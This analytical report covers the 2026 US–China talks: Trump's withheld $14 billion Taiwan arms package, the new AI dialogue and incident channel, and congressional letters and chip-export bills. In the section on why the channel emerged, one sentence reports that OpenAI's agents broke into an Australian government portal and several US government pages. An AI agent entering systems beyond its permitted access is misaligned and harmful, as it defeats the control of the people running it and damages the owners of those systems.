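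At first the delay looked routine. Analysts told Reuters that American administrations had for decades timed approvals of arms sales to Taiwan around sensitive meetings with Beijing. In February Xi told Trump to handle the sales with "prudence", and Trump told journalists that he was "talking" to Xi about them. The New York Times reported that month that the administration was holding the package back to avoid upsetting Xi before Trump's visit to Beijing, then planned for the end of March. Reuters' sources expected Trump to sign it after he returned.

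The visit slipped to mid-May, more than two months into the US war with Iran. On May 14, in a closed meeting of over two hours, Xi warned Trump that disagreement over Taiwan could put relations on a dangerous path and even lead to conflict. The Standard's *Trump lauds biggest summit as Xi talks tackle trade Iran* (2026) attributes this account to China's foreign ministry.

After the summit, Trump said that he had not decided on the arms package and called it a good "negotiating chip". Rubio said that American policy on Taiwan had not changed. Both statements could be true in a narrow sense, because no law specifies when a president must approve a sale. But Trump's description suggests that he would exchange the package for something, and he has not said publicly what he wants in return.

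His later answers were no clearer. On June 5 he told reporters, "We're looking at that," according to Taipei Times' *Washington still considering arms sale, Trump says* (2026). Asked whether he still planned to discuss the sale with Taiwan's president, William Lai, he replied, "I'll always talk to him." No sitting American president is known to have spoken directly with a Taiwanese president since 1979, so Beijing would probably have resented a call as well as the arms sale.

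Rubio said in June that the package was under review. In early August Representative Michael McCaul, a senior Republican, expected Trump to send it to Congress soon, according to Focus Taiwan's *Trump to send US$14 billion Taiwan arms package to Congress* (2026), but Trump did not. Beijing had reportedly threatened to cancel Xi's September visit to Washington if Trump approved the package. If the report is right, Beijing set a condition on the summit rather than merely making a parallel demand, but the report did not connect that condition to AI.

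By the time Xi arrived, analysts expected him to ask for more than a delay in the arms sale. Gonzalez (2026) wrote in *US allies fret their position could be weakened in China talks* that persuading Trump to halt the sale would be one of Xi's priorities. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group that often supports Trump, urged him to tell Xi that Taiwan's needs and American law would decide arms sales, and that he would not use the sales as leverage.

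In October a senior official told Bloomberg that Trump would decide "quite quickly" on a $14 billion arms sale to Taiwan. Trump has now met Xi three times this year without deciding. When a reporter asked on December 4 when he would decide, Trump said only that he would make a decision, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *140億美元對台軍售 川普：會做出決定*. He last approved an arms package for Taiwan in December 2025.

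### Taipei's reaction

Taiwan's officials have mostly responded to the delay by denying that anything is wrong. A week after the Beijing summit, they said Washington had not told them of any delay (Blanchard and Lee, *Taiwan says it has not been told by US of arms sales delays*, 2026). In June, Alexander Yui, Taiwan's representative in Washington, expected the sale to go ahead (Dang, *Taipei envoy sees US$14 billion arms package moving ahead under Trump*, 2026). Four days after Xi left Washington in September, the defence minister said American arms sales were unchanged, even though the package was still on hold (ABC News, *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged*, 2026).

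In October, Yui said Taiwan's main task before the next Trump–Xi meetings was to "make sure Taiwan is not on the menu". UNN's *Taiwan is awaiting Trump's decision on a $14 billion arms sale* (2026) relays the remark from Bloomberg. He also said that Washington could decide faster.

Taipei has good reasons to sound calm. A public complaint might annoy the one man who can approve the sale, and both Beijing and Taiwan's voters would take it as a sign that American support was in doubt. The government has also tried to show that it is willing to buy. In March Taiwan's parliament let it sign contracts for part of the $11 billion package before approving the spending, to meet a deadline. In May, after months of argument, parliament passed a $25 billion defence bill that should pay for the new air defences.

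Some Taiwanese experts think the talk of a bargain is exaggerated. Kuo Yu-jen, who directs a research institute in Taiwan, told AP that he did not consider the delays political (*Taiwan may take backseat when Xi, Trump meet for third time*, 2026). American factories "just can't produce so many of these missiles in a short period", he said, and American forces were using the same types against Iran. He also pointed to other cooperation, such as the joint coast guard patrols that the de facto American embassy made public last summer.

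Kuo's argument explains late deliveries better than it explains a missing approval. Washington does not have to deliver weapons as soon as it approves a sale. It has yet to deliver almost $30 billion of arms already approved for Taiwan, and some of those orders were late before Trump took office. He approved $11 billion of arms last December despite a shortage of missiles. The war with Iran may have changed the calculation since then, because American officials checked whether their own stocks were sufficient. One told The Japan Times that they had become much more likely to split the package into smaller parts.

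### How AI entered the economic talks

While the arms sales to Taiwan were pending, the officials already negotiating tariffs, led by Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, began to discuss AI. During the Beijing summit, Bessent said the delegations were discussing guardrails and would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other outsiders from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He thought Beijing was interested because the United States was ahead in AI.

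On May 19 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold government talks on AI. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), he speaks of promoting AI development and improving its governance, a much wider subject than Bessent's. The two governments had not held formal AI talks since their 2024 meeting in Geneva.

Bessent worked on the AI incident channel in preparatory meetings with Chinese officials the weekend before the September summit (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). These economic talks took place in New York, and officials also discussed early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The White House announced both the channel and the dialogue in a fact sheet on September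 25. The fact sheet also covered lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and Chinese purchases of at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

Neither government said what would count as an incident. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear how serious an event would have to be, or what each side would have to tell the other. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, officials still had to settle the details, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

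Trump showed little interest in going further. Before the September summit he posted that SI would be a big topic, but added "I want to leave it exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. Xi, at the White House, said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes both men.

In his November 10 speech, Bessent described the dialogue as a way to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Besides testing, he expected officials to exchange practices for keeping human judgment in control of the technology. The Straits Times reported that he also discussed the new trade and investment boards as other parts of the US–China relationship.

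Putting AI in the economic channel gives it regular attention from officials close to each leader, because Bessent and He meet often and both governments want the trade talks to continue. But if the truce collapsed, the AI talks could lose the officials who host them. The same negotiators can exchange concessions on AI for concessions on chips or tariffs more easily than a separate team of specialists could. They have less say over arms for Taiwan, because those decisions go through the State and Defense Departments to the president.

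### What each government said

The two governments' accounts of the Beijing summit differ most on Taiwan. Fox News (2026) reported that the White House didn't mention Taiwan in its summary of the talks, while the Chinese government put Xi's warning about Taiwan at the centre of its own. The White House also left Taiwan out of its longer list of results, according to The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump’s China visit highlights trade deals*.

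Washington summarized the day as a businesslike reset of trade, while Beijing presented it as the start of several years of "strategic stability", according to a Wall Street Journal comparison carried by To Vima (2026). But the White House accepted the Chinese phrase, writing in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) that Trump and Xi agreed on a relationship of strategic stability "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". The September version adds "respect", which Chinese officials regularly use to mean that Washington should not challenge Beijing on Taiwan or its political system. The addition may have been a small American concession or, equally, a courtesy to a guest.

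The September texts differ on AI almost only in wording. Their timetables also nearly match. The White House promised the next exchange "by November", and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said it would take place in November.

The accounts of Shenzhen differ more. Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". VOA, which the American government funds, noted that no written statement released after the talks included this. Xinhua reported only Xi's general wish that AI stay under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That wish is compatible with Bessent's account but does not mention armed forces.

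Bessent also gave two versions of the rule in the same interview. The first covered "any" military decision that an AI system makes, while the second said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first would require a person to take part whenever a drone chose a target, but the second might let the drone choose by itself as long as a person had ordered the operation. He did not define "major" or "involved", and an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is arguably involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research group, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations.

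Existing American plans would fit the narrower version more easily. *Bessent* (Frudd 2026), an Epoch Times article, reports that Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30 to expand the use of AI and drones. It also quotes Trump telling Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". A day or so earlier, Trump had told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed any "globalist" regulation of SI.

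A government can easily deny an unwritten understanding that only the other side has described. In 1974 Kissinger described Soviet assurances on emigration, Jackson added a figure for the number of emigrants, and Gromyko denied having given any assurances. Beijing has less reason to deny an understanding on human control, since Xi says he favours it. But if a Chinese or American weapon later acted without human control, the other government would have no written agreement to cite.

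### Did the arms delay help the AI talks?

The table puts the three subjects side by side.

| Date | Arms for Taiwan | AI | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Busan | Trump says Taiwan did not come up | Xi mentions possible cooperation | Truce agreed |
| December 2025 | Trump approves $11 billion | No government talks | Truce holds |
| February–March 2026 | $14 billion package ready but held back | Chinese experts call for cooperation | Preparations for the Beijing visit |
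| May 2026, Beijing | Xi warns of conflict; Trump undecided | Leaders agree to hold a dialogue | New boards on trade and investment |
| September 2026, Washington | Still on hold | Dialogue and incident channel announced | $30 billion of tariff cuts each way; coal purchases |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Still on hold | Bessent reports a rule on military AI | No new tariff agreement |
| Early December 2026 | Trump says he will decide | Details of the channel not published | Truce due to expire on January 10 |

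Since May, the AI talks have advanced at every summit while Trump has withheld $14 billion of arms from Taiwan. No official or document has described a link between the two, though a tacit trade could explain them, with Trump delaying the weapons and Xi cooperating on AI in return. Such a trade would have been strange for Trump, who wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". In return for delaying the weapons, he would presumably have wanted something he valued more than a dialogue, such as soybeans, coal or rare earths.

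The timing may also be a coincidence. Chinese experts were calling for AI talks before anyone knew that the $14 billion package would stall. In January, weeks after Trump approved the $11 billion package, Zhao Hai, of a state research academy, urged the two governments to revive their dialogue. In February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. AI Safety in China, a newsletter that records both appeals, cautions that expert views are not government policy, but Xi himself had mentioned AI cooperation at Busan.

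Events over the summer gave both governments a practical reason for a channel. Veja notes that OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal and several American government pages, and that other laboratories reported similar incidents. Whatever Trump decided about Taiwan, officials in Washington and Beijing would have had to consider what to do if an agent from one country entered the other's systems.

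The evidence is strongest for a third explanation, that Trump delayed the arms to protect trade and his meetings with Xi. The New York Times and Reuters both reported this motive for the first months of the delay. The Japan Times wrote that a record sale could endanger the truce. If Beijing did threaten to cancel Xi's visit, as it reportedly did, Trump would have had a reason to keep waiting after May. The usual practice of avoiding a sale just before a meeting also causes much longer delays when there are four meetings in eight months. But this practice can't explain the whole delay, since Trump had more than four months between the Beijing and Washington summits to sign a sale.

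If this third explanation is right, the delay may still have helped the AI talks without anyone trading one for the other. Officials prepared the AI agreements in the economic channel and announced them at summits, so anything that kept the summits going also kept the AI talks going. The talks have continued through other disputes. According to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, Trump and Xi announced the incident channel despite American anger at reports that Beijing had helped Iran attack US troops. November's dispute over chips did not stop the talks either. But the talks have not yet been tested by a major new arms sale to Taiwan, the kind of dispute that led Beijing to suspend nuclear weapons talks in 2024.

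Chinese military behaviour is also ambiguous. A Taiwanese source told Reuters in March that Beijing had reduced its military pressure to improve the atmosphere before Trump's visit. By November 12 China had flown 2,401 military sorties towards Taiwan this year, according to AP, against about 5,448 in all of 2025. The reduction might be Beijing's side of a bargain, or Beijing may have changed its methods, since its coast guard began patrolling off Taiwan's east coast in June and China recently held unannounced drills with more than 100 vessels near Taiwan and Japan.

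### What would settle it

The best evidence would be a record of officials discussing arms and AI in the same exchange. Notes from the New York talks might provide one, as might later interviews with the people involved, like those the Carnegie Endowment used to reconstruct Biden's China policy. If Bessent's team never discussed Taiwan arms with He's, any deliberate trade of arms for AI must have been made by Trump and Xi themselves or through another channel.

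Trump's timing would also help explain the delay. If he approved the package soon after the two governments renewed the truce, with no summit close by, that would suggest he had been protecting trade. If he still held it back months after a long renewal, the delay would look more like a lasting concession to Xi, or perhaps the result of a real shortage of missiles. If he sent Congress only the parts that American factories could spare, a shortage would become a more likely explanation.

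If China continued the AI dialogue after Washington approved the arms sale to Taiwan, it would be hard to argue that the dialogue had depended on the delay. If China suspended the dialogue, it could be responding to a broken bargain or simply retaliating. In 2022 Beijing suspended talks after Pelosi visited Taiwan, even though there had been no agreement that she would stay away. A private Chinese warning before the approval that AI talks would stop would be better evidence, because it would show that Beijing had made them conditional.

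Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit, at Trump's Doral resort near Miami. After Shenzhen, Reuters reported that the $30 billion of tariff cuts and the future of the truce would probably have to wait for that meeting. The truce originally ran to November 10, 2026, but The Straits Times has since reported that it expires on January 10, 2027. If Trump approves the Taiwan arms package between the G20 summit and January 10, Beijing will have only a few weeks to decide whether to retaliate through trade, through the AI dialogue or not at all. Splitting the package would let Trump test Beijing's reaction with a smaller sale first.

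## What members of Congress have demanded of an AI agreement, 2025–2026

In the two weeks around Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, members of Congress made at least four public appeals to the Trump administration about China. In two, they called for talks or an agreement on AI. In another, they asked Trump to seek the release of religious prisoners, and in the fourth they asked for weapons for Taiwan and criticised Chinese repression. They did not make an AI agreement conditional on Taiwan, human rights or trade in any of the four.

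The prominent bills, letters and resolutions of 2025 and 2026 also contain no such condition, though an obscure bill may, since members introduce thousands in each Congress. Such a bill might, for example, forbid the Treasury to spend money on the AI dialogue until the president certified that Beijing had freed Jimmy Lai, the jailed Hong Kong newspaper publisher. The closest existing law is the 2011 ban on bilateral work with China by NASA and the White House science office, to which Congress later added a human rights certification. But that law is much older than the AI dialogue and does not cover the Treasury, which has led the dialogue so far.

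### The four appeals

Twenty-nine House Democrats wrote to Rubio and Bessent on September 18. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, led the group with Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs. According to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026), the group wanted shared safety standards and "red lines", a standing channel for AI emergencies, action against the spread of advanced AI to third parties, and contact between American and Chinese researchers. They conceded that the two countries disagreed about much else but wanted the dialogue to be "focused and practical", which is close to asking that AI be walled off from other disputes. A week later Trump and Xi announced an incident channel, which met at least one of the four requests.

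On September 23, seventeen Democratic senators, led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, asked for much more. They wanted a formal agreement on how developers build, test and use the most advanced models, with "technological verification" that both sides were complying, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, reports that they also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development. The House letter covered size (a) and part of size (b), while the senators' proposal extended to size (c).

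The senators' demand for verification concerns AI itself, so it is not linkage. They compared the task with the nuclear negotiations between Washington and Moscow, which produced agreements that each side could check. They also wrote that talks with Beijing should not delay stronger safeguards in the United States.

Senators Chuck Grassley and Ted Budd, both Republicans, and Tim Kaine, a Democrat, led the letter on religious freedom. They asked Trump to press Xi to release detained pastors and members of religious minorities, including Tibetan Buddhists, Uyghur Muslims and Falun Gong practitioners. IANS lists ten signatories in all, seven Republicans and three Democrats.

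After the summit, 21 Democratic senators led by Jeanne Shaheen called for faster delivery of defence aid to Taiwan, including $1.3 billion from Congress and the stalled $14 billion arms package. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper citing a Taipei Times report, says they also condemned Lai's detention and a Chinese "ethnic unity" law, which they said codified the forced assimilation of Tibetans and Uyghurs. They thought Trump should have confronted Xi about Chinese military pressure on American allies.

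| Appeal | Signatories | Main request | Condition on an AI agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| House letter, September 18 | 29 Democrats | Standing dialogue and emergency channel on AI | None |
| Van Hollen letter, September 23 | 17 Democratic senators | Formal, verified AI agreement; consider a mutual pause | Verification only |
| Religious freedom letter, reported September 25 | 7 Republican and 3 Democratic senators | Release of religious prisoners | None |
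| Shaheen statement, reported October 2 | 21 Democratic senators | Arms for Taiwan; criticism of repression | None |

The press accounts do not show how many senators signed both the AI letter and the Taiwan statement. Senators who signed both would be the most likely to link the two subjects later. IANS names five of the 17 who signed the AI letter (Van Hollen, Ben Ray Luján, Maria Cantwell, Elizabeth Warren and Tammy Duckworth), and the Tribune names four of the 21 who signed the statement (Shaheen, Chuck Schumer, Dick Durbin and Jack Reed). No name appears in both groups. The two totals add up to 38, fewer than the number of Democrats in the Senate, so it is possible that no one signed both, though that would be surprising.

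The evidence of overlap is better on chips. Van Hollen, Luján and Warren signed an earlier letter, led by Senator Ron Wyden, that objected to Trump's suspension of export controls as part of a trade deal, according to *Wyden, Schumer, Warren and Cortez Masto Press Trump to Restore Export Controls*, from Wyden's office. So at least three of the senators who want a verified AI agreement with Beijing also object to giving up export controls in exchange for Chinese concessions.

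### Demands to keep Taiwan out of the bargain

Most of the demands about Taiwan are addressed to Trump, not Beijing. In May 2026 Shaheen and the Republican senator Thom Tillis led a letter urging him to notify Congress of the $14 billion package "as required by law", according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Ahead of Beijing Summit Shaheen Tillis Bipartisan Colleagues Urge President Trump*. However, the law sets no deadline for notifying Congress. After Trump called the package a negotiating chip, the two senators proposed a resolution affirming American ties with Taiwan. Tillis said that the United States must support Taiwan's "right to self-determination free from coercion or intimidation", and Shaheen called American support non-negotiable, according to Semafor's *Senators pitch bipartisan affirmation of US-Taiwan ties amid arms sale pause*.

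Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said that if Xi asked Trump not to help Taiwan, the answer should be "hell no". He too called the matter nonnegotiable. The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, had just published an article listing "the Taiwan question" among the subjects he wanted off-limits. KSL's *What Republicans want — and don't want — to see* (2026) reports both statements. Both men refuse to bargain over Taiwan, though Xie wants the United States to stop helping the island and Kennedy wants it to continue.

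Kennedy, Shaheen and Tillis are therefore asking for something closer to keeping Taiwan out of negotiations with China than to making it a condition of a deal. They do not want a president to trade Taiwan's weapons for Chinese concessions. Their demand would obstruct an AI agreement only if Beijing asked for something on Taiwan in return.

Demands about prisoners do require something of Beijing. Before the May summit, the House voted 414 to 0 for a non-binding resolution calling on Trump to give priority to the release of Lai and other political prisoners, according to Domino Theory's *Congress Pushes Back After Beijing Summit*. Members did not ask Trump to refuse any agreement if Lai stayed in prison. After the summit, Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee complained that Trump had failed to free him. Their statement, published by Senator Merkley's office as *Senate Foreign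 Relations Democrats Statement on Trump-Xi Summit*, also said that China must stop stealing American intellectual property and using rare earths as a weapon. They blamed Trump for getting too little from the summit but did not say he should have held up the AI dialogue to get more.

### Who supports the AI talks

Opinion on the AI talks does not closely follow party lines. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, told Semafor's *Debatable* after the May summit that the United States needed a dialogue with China to reach "some kind of international agreement". In September he signed the religious freedom letter. He evidently wants both an AI dialogue and the release of prisoners, and has not publicly made either conditional on the other.

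Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, is the warmest towards Beijing. He praised the September summit for bringing stability and called the relationship "too big to fail", but also said the United States must keep its lead in AI. Before the summit, John Curtis of Utah said he was "cautiously" supportive because he thought a stronger relationship made hard problems easier to solve. He added that he would worry if Trump made decisions "off the cuff". He and Shaheen had already written that the United States should speed up arms sales to Taiwan. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, has concentrated on chips. In July 2025 he objected to the sale of Nvidia's H20, an AI chip made for the Chinese market.

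Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat and one of the most sceptical senators, told Semafor that he was not sure China was "a trustworthy partner" and thought talks would probably lead to the theft of American intellectual property. His objection may be harder to overcome than any demand about Taiwan or prisoners, because Beijing could not answer it with a concession on another subject. Only good evidence that China was keeping an AI agreement would be likely to persuade him.

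James Walkinshaw, a House Democrat from Virginia who works on technology, argued two days after the midterm elections that the Chinese Communist Party does not want rogue AI agents in its computer systems "any more than we do" (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*). If he is right, Beijing has its own reasons to continue the dialogue, and members of Congress would gain little leverage by threatening to end talks that protect both countries.

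### Chips as a concession

The demands that come closest to restricting an AI agreement concern chips. In July 2025 a group of senators wrote to the commerce secretary that the United States should not be "trading away key technological advantages as if they are concessions" in trade talks, according to Senator Warner's office (2025). Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said during Xi's September visit that Trump was the first president to negotiate away export controls. Warren said Congress should set AI export policy by law instead of leaving it to talks with China. The White House replied that Biden had let critical technology flow overseas and that Trump's controls were the strictest in modern history. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports the exchange.

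This dispute now centres on the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets military policy. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so members attach measures to it that might never get a vote of their own. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on December 3 Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include three chip bills in the final text. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Both houses still have to pass the defence bill, and Trump has to sign it.

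Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced the Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act, the fourth bill in the table, because existing law controls the shipment of chips but not their rental over the internet. In its *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026), the advocacy group ARI urged the Senate to pass the bill.

| Bill | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 | Effect on what a president could offer Beijing |
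|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bar sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, and restrict Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips abroad | Cleared for the final defence bill | Removes the best chips but leaves the older H200 |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Cleared for the final defence bill | Removes very little |
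| MATCH Act | Press allies to limit sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and apply US rules to their companies if they refuse | Cleared for the final defence bill | Removes much of the room to relax equipment controls |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department require licences for remote use of controlled chips | Passed by the House; not one of the three cleared bills | Removes nothing, because the department could choose when to use the power |

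An earlier version of the AI Overwatch Act, introduced in the House, was much weaker. It gave Congress 30 days to block certain chip licences by joint resolution, according to Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Congress has never stopped an arms sale with the same power. Under a ban in law, the president would instead have to persuade Congress to change the law before he could sell Blackwell chips during those 18 months.

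Trump has repeatedly said he opposes selling Blackwell chips to China, so the ban would rule out a concession he says he does not want to make. He might reconsider if Beijing offered something large in return, such as a verified limit on training. The law would still let him license the H200, but that is a weak offer. By September, according to Roll Call, Nvidia had said that the licences granted in May for H200 sales had drawn little interest. The company has since stopped selling the chip in China.

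The AI Overwatch ban also differs from section 402, under which the Soviet Union could regain normal tariffs by letting people emigrate. As Eastland describes it, the ban would last for a fixed minimum period whatever Beijing does about Xinjiang, Taiwan or AI, so it is not a condition. It would give Congress no influence over Chinese conduct and would reduce the president's.

The MATCH Act, whose sponsors include Schumer and the Republican Pete Ricketts, could restrict the president for longer. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, then extend US controls to those allies' companies if their governments refused to act. The Dutch government has objected on behalf of ASML, a Dutch company that makes chip-printing machines and expects about a fifth of this year's revenue to come from China. Negotiators softened one part of the bill, so ASML would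 need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of being banned from doing so. The administration could therefore offer China a small concession by granting some of those permits.

The Chip Security Act might even help with an agreement of size (c), since inspectors could more easily count chips that report their location. But it covers only chips exported from the United States, not those already in China or made there. Beijing is also suspicious of the idea. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking functions in its H20 chip. American industry groups wrote in September that the bill would reinforce the perception that foreign customers could not trust American products.

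The bills have better prospects than similar ones had last year. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied successfully, with White House support, to remove the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers first call on advanced chips. Nvidia is weaker now, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly resigned in November over a scandal involving a Singapore company under investigation for breaking US export controls. The White House had not endorsed the three bills by November 11 but had added provisions on overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Those additions suggest that Trump does not intend to veto that bill.

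Beijing has said that these and similar measures would "severely undermine the international economic and trade order". Congress may pass the defence bill this month, at about the time Trump and Xi meet at the G20 and weeks before the trade truce expires. If it does, Beijing might retaliate against the AI dialogue, even though no law connects the two. But Beijing kept talking about AI after the Commerce Department's chip rule in November, and in 2019 it finished a trade deal despite the Hong Kong Act.

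### The new Congress

Democrats won control of both houses in November, and the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become Speaker, strongly supports the chip restrictions. Any bill that has not become law by January 3 lapses, so if the defence bill fails, the sponsors will have to start again. The Remote Access Security Act will also lapse unless the Senate passes it first.

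Supporters of an AI agreement will gain more control over the agenda. If the senior Democrats on each committee become chairs, as they usually do, Meeks will lead House Foreign Affairs, Cantwell will lead Senate Commerce and Warren will lead Senate Banking, which handles export controls. They could hold hearings on the AI dialogue and demand to know what Bessent has agreed to. Warren would also be well placed to stop Trump from trading chips for an agreement. John Hickenlooper has proposed a Senate select committee to coordinate work on AI, and Van Hollen has proposed a joint panel of both houses.

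Democrats will also choose which China measures come to a vote. In September Republican senators blocked a bipartisan resolution by Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, that condemned Chinese intimidation of critics abroad. Merkley complained that they blocked it while Xi was in the country. Next year his party could schedule such votes just before a summit, when they would embarrass Trump most. Some of the senators who wrote this year's appeals will be gone, however, because Shaheen, Durbin and Tillis did not run again.

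Trump will still be able to veto bills, so a stand-alone condition on AI talks is unlikely to become law without many Republican votes. Democrats could attach one to a spending bill that Trump needed to sign, as Congress did with NASA in 2011. So far their leaders have shown no interest in this, and it would be hard to reconcile with their request for more AI diplomacy.

### Which demands could stop an agreement

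The current demands cannot stop the president from opening an incident channel, because he needs no vote to do so. But meeting a demand might damage the channel. If Trump released the $14 billion arms package for Taiwan to satisfy Shaheen and Tillis, Beijing might respond by suspending the AI dialogue, as it suspended nuclear talks in 2024. The senators would not intend this, but most would probably accept the risk because they treat arming Taiwan as an obligation. Prisoner releases would not carry this risk, because Beijing would have agreed to them.

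A shared rule on testing or use could take effect without a vote in Congress if it bound only the two governments. The nuclear statement of 2024 needed no vote, and neither would a rule on military AI. A rule that bound private developers would probably need a law, to which members could add amendments about Taiwan or Xinjiang. The bill would ordinarily need 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore support from both parties. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal, would require independent audits of AI companies and let the government intervene when a model posed a catastrophic risk, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. If it passed first, a president could promise Xi audits that American law already required.

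Verified limits on training would be the most vulnerable to opposition in Congress. The 17 senators who asked for a formal agreement are 50 short of the 67 needed for a treaty, and they asked Trump only to consider a pause. Even if Democrats held 51 seats and all voted for a treaty, they would need 16 Republicans. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who also signed the House letter, have instead proposed a law that would freeze development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. This law would be even harder to pass because the freeze would not depend on China joining.

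Concessions on Taiwan would be the surest way to lose a treaty vote. Thirty-four senators can defeat a treaty, and 21 Democrats have already signed a statement demanding more arms for the island. Kennedy, Curtis and other Republicans would very likely join them if Trump promised Xi that he would stop arms sales. A demand about prisoners might instead gain votes. Seven Republicans signed the religious freedom letter, and Beijing might win over one or two of these signers, while giving up little, by freeing some of the pastors before the vote.

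Trade complaints look like less of a threat to an AI agreement, because Wyden and his colleagues mostly accuse Trump of making poor deals and have not objected to an agreement on AI. Chip exports are the exception. If Beijing would accept a limit on training only in return for Blackwell processors, Congress would have to approve the limit and also relax the ban in the AI Overwatch Act. At least three of the senators who signed the AI letter have already objected to such an exchange.

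## Ways to keep an AI agreement separate, and how they could fail

Most American specialists who wrote about the AI talks in 2026 wanted to keep chip export controls out of them. They disagreed about whether Washington should tighten those controls in the meantime, and at least one proposed trading the controls for safety commitments.

### Proposals on AI talks and chips

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) make the most modest proposal, that government experts from both countries meet regularly to compare how they test models before release and how they reduce the risks they find. The experts would start with AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks or make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and with errors that could damage critical infrastructure. They would not discuss export controls or Chinese access to the most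 capable American models, and American officials would not press China to restrict open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

Under this plan the two governments would talk without bargaining, and each would adopt precautions for its own reasons, not in exchange for the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander think the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons came about this way, because each government had its own reasons to keep people in control and they negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. If neither side is giving anything up, Beijing has less to withhold after an arms sale, and Congress has no bargain to attach a demand to. But the plan could produce only an agreement of size (a), and perhaps a joint statement. MacCarthy and Schonander say the two governments should not aim for a binding treaty or even shared norms.

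In her Bloomberg column *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) also wants the talks "insulated from the rest of the US-China economic contest", partly because Beijing is suspicious of them. A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. If American negotiators used the talks to get concessions on technology, they would seem to confirm that suspicion.

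In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on Biden's National Security Council, proposes confining the talks to safety while tightening chip controls. He estimates that China is about eight months behind the United States in AI, and argues that its leaders worry more about this gap than about criminals or terrorists misusing a model. He expects them to reject or break any limit that would slow them down as long as they think they can catch up. Tighter controls, he thinks, could widen the gap to eighteen or twenty-four months. Beijing would then have more reason to fear American systems, and might accept limits on its own systems in order to restrain American ones.

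McGuire would not offer to relax the controls in return for anything, but they are still meant to change what Beijing will accept on AI, and Beijing is unlikely to treat them as unrelated. Anthropic, an American AI company, has also called for tighter controls. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in Domino Theory, objected that publicly attributing Chinese progress to theft and loopholes would make technical safety talks harder. More seriously, Brundage and Werner (2025) warned in *America First Meets Safety First* that Chinese leaders might speed up plans to invade Taiwan if they came to see American AI as a threat to their hold on power. McGuire's pressure could then help cause the kind of crisis that an AI agreement would have to survive.

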